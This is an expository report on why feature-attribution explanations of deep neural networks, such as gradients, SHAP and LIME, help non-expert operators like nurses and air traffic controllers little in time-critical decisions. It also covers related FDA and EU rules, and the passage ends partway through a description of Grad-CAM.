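# The limits of explaining a neural network's feature weighting to non-experts in time-critical decisions

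## What it means for a deep network to weight a feature

A deep neural network is a program that turns a set of inputs into an output, such as a risk score or a label for an image, through several layers of simple arithmetic. Many people who act on these outputs have no training in machine learning. Designers often give them an explanation alongside the output, usually a short list or a coloured picture of the inputs that counted most. How much this can help someone who has only seconds or minutes to decide depends on what it means for an input to "count", which is less clear in a deep network than the list or picture makes it seem.

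A nurse might see an alarm warning that a patient is deteriorating, with three "top factors" listed below it: high lactate (a blood value that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen), falling blood pressure and a fast heart rate. The nurse has other patients waiting and less than a minute to decide whether to call a doctor. In this report, an operator is someone like this nurse, who has no training in machine learning but must act on a model's output. Operators are often experts in the task itself. The nurse's decision is time-critical because the harm to the patient may grow in the time it would take to check the advice.

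The case is invented, but hospitals use very similar alarms. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined one at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, a network named COMPOSER uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next four hours. If the score is above a threshold when a nurse opens the chart, an alert appears with the model's "top reasons", and the nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor at once. The study reports which answers nurses gave, but not how long they took. Over the five months after the launch, 9.5 per cent of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4 per cent that the team's statistical model projected without the alert.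 This is encouraging, but the study was a before-and-after comparison with no randomised control group, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also measured the alert as a whole, so it does not show whether the list of reasons contributed to the result.

### Why a deep network has no fixed weights

A feature is an input to a model, such as a lab value, a pixel region or a word. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which starts from 40 clinical variables, including lactate and three blood-pressure readings. Layers of small units turn these features into a risk score. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable constants, called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a simple change such as replacing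 a negative sum with zero. A program sets the parameters during training. It repeatedly runs past cases through the network (more than 90,000 hospital encounters for COMPOSER), compares the output with what happened to the patient, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. COMPOSER has one layer of 40 units and another of 25, with a few thousand parameters in total, while networks that process images commonly have millions.

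Engineers often call a network's parameters "weights", which suggests that each feature has its own weight. This is true of some models. For example, a risk score might be 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is a patient's lactate and *b* is the fall in their blood pressure, both rescaled. If *b* increases by 0.3, the score increases by 0.3 for every patient. The weights 2 and 1 fully describe how the score depends on the two features.

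Some widely used alarms are close to this type. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Epic Deterioration Index since 2017. The index is an ordinal logistic regression, which forms a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the sum into a risk. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that at Stanford Hospital the index combines 31 clinical measures every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse and the physician at a score of 65. So it helps to know what kind of model produced a list of "top factors" before interpreting it.

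Now take a different score:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

In words: add the two features, subtract 1, and put 0 in place of any negative result. This is a single unit of the kind from which engineers build deep networks. Here is what happens when the fall in blood pressure worsens from 0.5 to 0.8 in patients with different lactate values:

| Lactate (*a*) | *f* at *b* = 0.5 | *f* at *b* = 0.8 | Change in *f* | Change in 2*a* + *b* |
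|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The function is the same for every patient, but the same change in blood pressure can add its full amount to one patient's score and nothing to another's. The function has weights in the engineer's sense, since it multiplies both *a* and *b* by 1. Someone who read off those weights would wrongly conclude that a rise of 0.3 in *b* always adds 0.3 to the score, when it adds nothing for the first patient in the table.

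A network that stacks many such units is harder to read, but it is still the same kind of function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible patients is divided into regions, each with its own linear formula and weights. For *f* there are two regions, on either side of the line *a* + *b* = 1. A large network can have an enormous number of regions, and a patient whose values change slightly may move from one to another.

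COMPOSER also has a layer called "weighted", which uses another kind of weight. The layer multiplies each reading by a factor that equals 1 when the reading is fresh and shrinks as the reading ages. At the initial setting, before training, a day-old lactate value enters the network at about 54 per cent of its size. The factor describes how quickly a reading goes stale and has little to do with how much lactate raised a patient's risk.

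Someone therefore has to construct the number shown beside "blood pressure" on the nurse's screen. This number is a feature score, called an attribution in the technical literature, and it measures how much a feature contributed to one particular output. For the patient with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.8, whose risk is 1.8, one reasonable procedure measures how fast the output changes as each feature rises a little. This gives 1 for both features. Another measures how much the output would fall if the feature were zero, which gives 1.8 for lactate and 0.8 for blood pressure. Both calculations are correct, but only the second puts lactate first. The methods in wide use involve subtler choices of the same sort, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of them, concludes that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Cutting the list off at three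 factors is another choice. A different designer could have given the nurse a different summary for the same patient and the same network.

### One alarm, the whole model, and models that people can read

A feature score describes a single output, and it can differ from the feature's influence on the model overall. The function *f* stays at zero until lactate and the fall in blood pressure together exceed 1, and then rises with both. Blood pressure therefore matters to *f* overall, even though it had no effect for the patient with zero lactate. Shashikumar and colleagues described their model more broadly, using heat maps (feature scores shown as colours) of the 15 variables that did most to raise the risk score in the hours before sepsis. Temperature, white-cell count and heart rate were among the top variables. But the nurse wants to know about one patient, and a pattern over many patients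 may not hold for that one. She may also be tempted to turn the factors from a few alarms into a rule of thumb about the system, which would be sound for a linear score but is risky for a deep network. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different heat map.

All of the scores so far are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own calculation a person can read, such as a short rule list or a points score. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone could take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The score 2*a* + *b* passes easily, but a linear model can still be unreadable if it has thousands of inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks reading a model is different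 enough from explaining it afterwards to need different vocabulary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she proposes calling approximations to a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". "Summary" does seem the safer word for the list on the nurse's screen.

Even readable weights can be misread. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), the size and sign of a weight in a linear model directly indicate the feature's contribution. But this may reveal little about the world. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight shows exactly what vaccination adds to the model's score, but it is a poor guide to what a vaccine does for a patient.

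### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its output on the input in question. It is plausible if it seems right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often run the two together, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all where someone with power over others takes it for the model's reasoning. (Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending.)

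Hospital data show how a faithful explanation can differ from a convincing one. The hour at which staff order a lab test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does, according to a review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Staff collect routine samples in the early morning and test at odd hours when a patient worries them. Suppose a network had learned to use this timing. (COMPOSER's designers tried to keep their model from using a similar shortcut, how often staff measure something.) The nurse might well take a faithful list of the network's top features for a glitch, because it would start with "time of lactate order", while a list that started with "high lactate" would look convincing but misdescribe the model.

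Nobody can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful just by finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Shashikumar and colleagues observe that COMPOSER's leading factors are clinically related to sepsis. This offers some reassurance that the network attends to medically relevant data, but it is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. If a designer adjusts the list until clinicians approve of it, their approval also shows only that it is plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for this reason, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive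 its user about the model's rationale.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and suggest that the first model predicts a man will be arrested because he is black, even though the first model doesn't use race.

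An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's calculation. The example is far-fetched, but it means that a trial in which operators do better with explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful.

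Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would simply be the model, so every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that strict faithfulness will probably never be found. They propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input, and ask whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems the more useful standard for the ward, where a list that is right about the leading factor in the cases that matter could still help. But someone has to do the measuring, and the available tests are indirect and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

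### Why the model gave this output, whether it is right, and what is making the patient ill

Even a perfectly faithful list of factors explains only why the model produced its output, and the nurse more urgently needs to know whether the patient is deteriorating. In the emergency-department data on which Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER, only 20.1 per cent of the hourly alarms were true, though across the test groups about half of the false alarms concerned patients with a suspected infection, a need for ventilation or some other serious problem within three days. A procedure that ranks features will produce three top factors for a false alarm as readily as for a true one. All three may accurately describe what raised the score, such as high lactate, even when the score is wrong.

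The factors also don't show what is causing the illness, and so what to treat. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Fewer of those patients did die, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "Asthma: lowers risk" would be a faithful explanation of the model's output, but an operator who took it for a medical fact and gave asthmatic patients less urgent care would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that most feature scores describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

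Designers who show operators explanations nevertheless hope that these will help answer the nurse's question, reducing both underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and overreliance, which is following wrong advice. Doing both requires the explanation to look different to the operator when the model is mistaken. A list that made every alarm more convincing would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

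## Establishing what must be explained, to whom, and in how much time

An explanation can help an operator only if it answers a question the operator has. Before choosing a method, a designer should therefore write down that question, who else will read the explanation, and how many seconds the operator can spare for it. Developers often skip this step. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, complain that most work on explanations for air traffic controllers (ATCOs) has started from researchers' intuitions about what controllers want.

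### Five questions behind one alarm

The nurse with the deterioration alarm might want to know whether the alarm is real, whether an artefact triggered it, what would change the model's output, what she should do, or how she will justify her decision later. A feature score is most useful for spotting an artefact. It helps a little with what would change the output and with the later justification, but not with whether the alarm is real or what she should do.

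The urgent question is usually whether the alarm is real. A user can't tell this from feature scores, because false alarms have top factors too. It would help more to know how often alarms at this level turn out to be true. In the emergency-department data, only about one in five of COMPOSER's hourly alarms was true, and a nurse would probably learn more about the alarm in front of her from that rate than from its three top factors.

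An artefact is a value that reflects a measurement fault rather than the patient's state. Lactate, for example, can rise in a blood sample that waits too long before analysis. If lactate heads the list of factors behind an alarm and the nurse knows that the sample stood for an hour, she has good reason to doubt the alarm. But she has to know about the delay already, and the list has to reflect accurately what drove the alarm. A plain warning that a value is old, missing or out of range would help her in much the same way without any feature scores.

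What would change the output is a harder question than it looks. Take the earlier patient with a lactate term of 2 and a blood-pressure term of 0.8, whose output under *f*(*a*, *b*) = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) was 1.8, and suppose that the alarm sounds above 1.2. Setting each feature to zero gave feature scores of 1.8 and 0.8, so lactate looks more than twice as important. Yet the alarm would stop if either term fell by the same amount, 0.6. The feature scores don't include the alarm threshold, and they add up to 2.6, which is more than the whole output, so nobody could work out the answer from them. Researchers call the missing answer a counterfactual explanation: it names a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. (It is still about the model. Lowering the lactate figure in the record would silence the alarm without helping the patient.)

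The nurse also can't determine what to do from a feature score alone. The score can mislead her about treatment, as the asthma example showed. Even when it doesn't, she can't tell from "high lactate" whether to repeat the test, give fluids or call a doctor, so she needs a recommendation or a protocol.

The last question, how to justify the decision, usually comes up hours or weeks later, and may come from a supervisor, an investigator or the patient's family. A stored list of factors is useful as a record of what the nurse saw on the screen, but to justify her decision she will also have to say what she found at the bedside and why she acted on it.

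### What controllers and critical-care clinicians ask for

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries by video, for two to three and a half hours each. They asked each controller to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had detected a conflict between aircraft and advised turning one and changing the altitude of another. They then went through 11 goals a controller might have at that point, such as ensuring safety, resolving a disagreement with the system or documenting the decision. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether the controller would need an explanation.

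All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report, and seven wanted one for talking to a supervisor. When the advice matched their own plan, all but one said they needed no explanation. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted an explanation. One of them thought it could completely change their decision, while another controller saw little use for an explanation of advice they had already rejected. Five found explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system as a whole, and one pointed out that someone who distrusts the system will be sceptical about its explanations too.

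The controllers then sorted the goals by importance. They put safety first and reporting and talking to supervisors last, because they saw these as matters for managers or paperwork that doesn't affect live traffic. With only eight controllers, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The controllers agreed most about wanting explanations for writing reports, a task they considered marginal to their work and do when there is time to read. Six also wanted explanations to learn from the system, and six to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently, but two controllers said these goals mattered more after the operation than during it.

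Some controllers wanted to know which factors the system had considered. Others wanted safety margins, a preview of what would happen if they accepted the advice, or a few keywords stating which aircraft a new heading would keep apart. Fennedy and colleagues recount that an earlier European project had tried feature scores, using three tools to show controllers the features behind predicted take-off delays. The controllers criticised all three for failing to convey why the chosen features mattered operationally. Better feature scores wouldn't help a controller who wanted to know about separation between aircraft.

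This evidence comes from eight people saying what they would want in an imagined situation. A controller who sees no need for an explanation when the advice matches the plan may be wrong, since both can share the same mistake. Still, the evidence suggests that designers should expect operators to skip explanations in those cases.

Intensive-care clinicians seem to value explanations somewhat more. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians looked at two patients on a desktop prototype that used two explanation methods, each listing three main factors per patient. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors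 matched it.

This didn't trouble the clinicians much. Twelve of the 14 talked about using the factors as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would probably always take an alarm seriously, even with a poor explanation, and then work out for herself what was wrong.

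Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for building initial trust, and matter less as clinicians become familiar with the tool, especially if they are already experts. This is plausible, but closer to a prediction than a measurement, because they interviewed each clinician in a single session and the decision tools the clinicians had used before were not AI-driven. Both alarms in the exercise were correct by design, so the interviews can't show whether a list of factors helps anyone recognise a false alarm. The clinicians could tolerate conflicting factors because they knew the prediction was right, which a nurse on the ward would not yet know.

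The clinicians' requests fit the five questions fairly well. Ten preferred information they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, to routine facts such as length of stay. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. Unlike a ranking of features, that information bears on whether the alarm is real.

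Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in intensive-care patients with sepsis. Sixty-four of the studies reported some form of explainability, but usually as a ranking of features for the model overall. Few connected the explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or clinicians' behaviour. A feature ranking may help a hospital decide whether to trial the model, or help an engineer find a suspicious feature. It is less useful to a nurse. For example, age was one of the predictors the studies most often highlighted, but a nurse already knows the patient's age and can't change it.

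Only 38 of the 75 studies reported calibration, which is whether about 30 in 100 patients given a 30 per cent risk of death do die. The nurse would need this, among other things, to judge how seriously to take a high score, but developers reported it much less often than explanations. Only three studies evaluated a model prospectively. The review excluded models that only detect the onset of sepsis, so the proportions may differ for bedside alarms, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be much better.

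### Working out a time budget

Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of explainability, as quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, an explanation should reach the human with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. A designer can calculate how much time is available. If a decision loses its value after 20 seconds, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the advice and 7 to carry out the action, 8 seconds remain for considering the advice and any explanation of it.

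In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, family background and tuition debts. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw feature scores as red and green highlighting on the table, as a bar chart, or as a written description. The analysis covered 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

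A statistical model of the final decision times estimated the time without an explanation at about 4 seconds. Each time in the table is these 4 seconds multiplied by the estimated multiplier for that display, and its range is 4 seconds multiplied by the limits of the multiplier's 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Display | Time relative to no explanation | Estimated time | Within 8 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
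| No explanation | 1 | 4.0 s | Yes |
| Highlighting | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.6) | 7.6 s (5.4 to 10.3) | Just |
| Bar chart | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.9) | 12.8 s (8.2 to 19.5) | No |
| Text | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.9) | 16.0 s (10.8 to 23.4) | No |

Only highlighting fits within the time limit, with 0.4 seconds to spare, but the upper end of its interval is over the limit. Even the lower end of the bar chart's interval is over the limit.

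These multipliers are a rough guide. The study had no time limit, and some participants took several minutes over a single case. People with a deadline would probably read faster and less carefully, and the experiments with deadlines covered in a later section are better evidence of how time pressure affects their decisions. The participants had also just studied the same table to make their first choice, so the highlighting appeared on data they knew. An operator who sees the data, the advice and the highlighting all at once might need longer. The bar charts and texts came from a second round of the study with a different underlying model, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

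Budgeting for a typical time also overlooks the slowest decisions. Across all the displays, the median final decision took 5.9 seconds but the mean was 13.2, so a minority of decisions took far longer than the rest. If an operator must finish within 8 seconds nearly every time, a display with a typical decision time of 7.6 seconds is too slow. A designer would do better to time real operators with the real display and look at the slowest tenth of decisions.

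The longer times apply when the AI's advice contradicts the operator, which is when an explanation might matter. When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took only 54 per cent as long, so the bar chart would take about 7 seconds and fit the time available. But the controllers said they didn't need an explanation when the AI agreed with them.

Spillner and colleagues found that highlighting, the display that fits, had no significant effect on whether participants switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first choice. A bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by about 5, and text by about 6.5. But these larger effects are not evidence of a benefit. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 77 per cent of cases when the AI was right and in 73 per cent when it was wrong, so for them the text mainly made the AI more persuasive.

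The time allowed so far covers only looking at an explanation and deciding, and people may not read what they look at. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well, and the case was an easy one in which the AI agreed with everybody. Still, participants spent less than 5 seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45 per cent of cases.

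Checking the advice takes longer still. Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check advice with the help given. A nurse can read "high lactate" in a second, but to find out whether the value is genuine, she may have to open the record, ask when a colleague drew the sample, or repeat the test. If she has no time for any of these, the feature score may still direct her attention, but she can't use it to verify the alarm before she has to act.

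### What American and European rules require

Regulators have also had to decide whether a professional can review a machine's advice in the time available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its 29 January guidance on when software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria from the governing statute. Criterion 4 requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so rely on their own judgement and not primarily on the software.

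FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead a person to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations, when people can't adequately consider other information, and cites a 2004 conference paper in support.

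FDA's idea of urgency extends well beyond seconds and minutes. In one example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA's oversight. The example appears under Criterion 3, which separates software that supports a professional's judgement from software that directs it. FDA also lists alarms for sepsis and patient deterioration as devices, partly because they support time-critical decisions.

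A vendor therefore can't avoid regulation of an urgent alarm by adding a list of top factors. For software without a deadline, such a list might count in its favour. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails Criterion 4 partly because the doctor has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". But the guidance does not prescribe feature scores, and much of what it does recommend is different, such as a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, and a notice of missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. That notice would directly address the nurse's question about artefacts. The guidance is not binding and does not cover which requirements apply once software is a device, so it neither requires a hospital to show feature scores beside an urgent alarm nor forbids it from doing so.

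The European Union's AI Act contains three relevant articles. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 concerns human oversight. The people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article requires feature scores. A provider could offer them as one aid to interpretation, but it would be hard to defend them under Article 14 if operators had no time to read them or followed wrong advice more often because of them. (The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, which leaves out many drone operators.)

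Article 86 protects a different reader, the person affected by the decision. For certain decisions, that person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices as such. The explanation comes after the decision, so the 8-second limit does not apply to it. An explanation that satisfies Article 86 could therefore be several paragraphs long, which would make it useless on an alarm screen.

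The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postpones most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13 and 14. The postponed obligations will apply to stand-alone systems (those in Annex III) from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products, so a sepsis alarm probably belongs to the later group.

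Article 86 is outside Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the Act's general application date as 2 August 2026. That date did not change, although FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes an exception for provisions with their own dates. The right to an explanation in Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the right depends on a category of high-risk systems whose main obligations have not yet begun.

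The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score from the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. That may have been true, but according to the judgment, an Austrian court had found that it did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score.

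According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It did not explicitly ask for feature scores. A company that wanted to rely on them would have to consider whether a post-hoc explanation describes the procedure actually applied, which depends on whether the explanation is faithful.

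The ruling concerns the customer, who has time to study an explanation, and gives the person operating the system no right to one. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the ruling would probably not cover an alarm that a nurse actually assesses herself.

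## Computing feature scores and the choices that change them

A vendor that wants to list "top factors" beside an alarm can compute them in at least six established ways. Most of these can be worked out by hand for the small alarm score *f*(*a*, *b*) = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). For a patient with a lactate term *a* of 2 and a blood-pressure term *b* of 1, the score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Most methods compare the patient's input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0, which leaves a rise of 2 to explain. In the formulas below, *x* is the patient's input, *x′* is the baseline and *d* is the number of features.

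### The gradient and occlusion

The gradient is the measure used earlier of how fast the output changes as one feature rises slightly:

gradient score of feature *i* = ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

Near (2, 1), the function is *a* + *b* − 1. If either *a* or *b* rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01, so both features score 1. The calculation takes one forward and one backward run through the network, using the same method that adjusts the parameters during training, so it can run live wherever the model can.

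But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one feature and the output 1 − e^(−5*x*). Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out by then. Likewise, when a risk model's output is near its maximum, the findings that raised it could get near-zero scores. Gradients can also differ sharply between similar patients. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input, but it needs an extra pass for each copy.

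Occlusion, the other measure used earlier, removes a feature and runs the model again:

occlusion score of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* set to its baseline value)

The output without lactate is *f*(0, 1) = 0, so lactate scores 2 − 0 = 2. The output without the fall in blood pressure is *f*(2, 0) = 1, so blood pressure scores 2 − 1 = 1. This method needs one model run for each feature plus one for the original input, or 41 runs for COMPOSER's 40 variables. For an image, engineers usually slide a patch across it and run the model once at each position.

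The scores again add up to more than the output, because occlusion double-counts the part that depends on both features being present. With redundant features, the scores add up to less than the output. If two findings are present and either is enough to trigger an alarm, removing just one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, answers the question of how to divide the whole rise from the baseline to the patient. It moves the input in a straight line from one to the other and averages the gradient on the way:

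IG score of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) d*α*

At a fraction *α* of the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the input is (2*α*, *α*) and the output is max(0, 3*α* − 1). The output stays at zero until *α* reaches 1/3, so both gradients are 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, and each average 2/3. A feature's score is its change in value times its average gradient, which gives 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 for lactate and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 for blood pressure.

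These scores add up to 2, the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness. It holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of every feature's gradient times the distance that feature moved, and these changes add up to the total rise in the output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. The program can check this approximation using completeness. If it used only four points here, at *α* = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, it would find a gradient of 1 at three of them and report scores of 1.5 and 0.75. The total of 2.25 would show that it needs more points. The method can run live with enough computing power, but it takes far more computation than a single gradient.

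The straight-line path is also a choice. Raising lactate all the way first and then blood pressure splits the rise in the model's output equally, with 1 for each feature. Raising blood pressure first gives lactate 2 and blood pressure 0. These splits and the straight line's are all complete, meaning that the scores add up to the full rise of 2.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values avoid choosing between these orders by averaging over them. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the features:

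| Order in which features arrive | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | *f*(2, 0) − *f*(0, 0) = 1 | *f*(2, 1) − *f*(2, 0) = 1 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | *f*(2, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 2 | *f*(0, 1) − *f*(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Many orders share the same calculation, so the general formula groups them by *S*, the set of features that arrive before feature *i*:

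*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other rule has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but it takes *v* as given. Someone still has to decide what the model's output is when only some features are present, because an ordinary model can't compute that without substitutes for the missing values.

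The other difficulty is computing time. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2^*d* subsets of *d* features, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. At 26 milliseconds a run, that would take about seven and a half hours. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, could use all 128 subsets for a dataset with seven features, but had to sample 3,000 for one with 20.

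In 2017, Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP to a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values. Their general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples subsets of the features and fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs. The sum must match the outputs for the patient and for the baseline. In the example, the two scores must add up to 2 and be as close as possible to the outputs for lactate alone (1) and blood pressure alone (0). The best fit is again 1.5 and 0.5. With many features, KernelSHAP only estimates the Shapley values, and a second run with different samples may change the order of features with similar scores. TreeSHAP is faster and exact, but it works for models built from decision trees and not for deep networks.

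### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a 2016 method that answers the question of which simple model best imitates the complex one around this input. It makes many copies of the input with some features removed, runs them all, and chooses a simple function *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + a penalty for complexity

where *z* is one of the copies and *π*(*z*) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of *g* are the feature scores.

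The example has four possible copies. The output is 2 with both features, 1 with lactate alone, and 0 with blood pressure alone or with neither. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, and each removal halves the weight. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit is −0.44, plus 1.67 if lactate is present and 0.67 if blood pressure is. For this patient the fit gives 1.89, close to the real output of 2. If all copies had equal weight, the scores would be 1.5 and 0.5. As the weight of copies with features removed shrank, the scores would approach 2 and 1, the same as occlusion. Someone has to choose how "local" the explanation should be, with no obvious right answer for a nurse's purposes. LIME runs the model once for each copy, and it usually uses hundreds or thousands of copies.

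Grad-CAM is for images. It answers the question of which broad regions supported a particular label, such as "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray. A convolutional network, the usual kind for this method, turns the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, averages the gradient of the label's score over each map *Aᵏ*, and uses the averages as weights:

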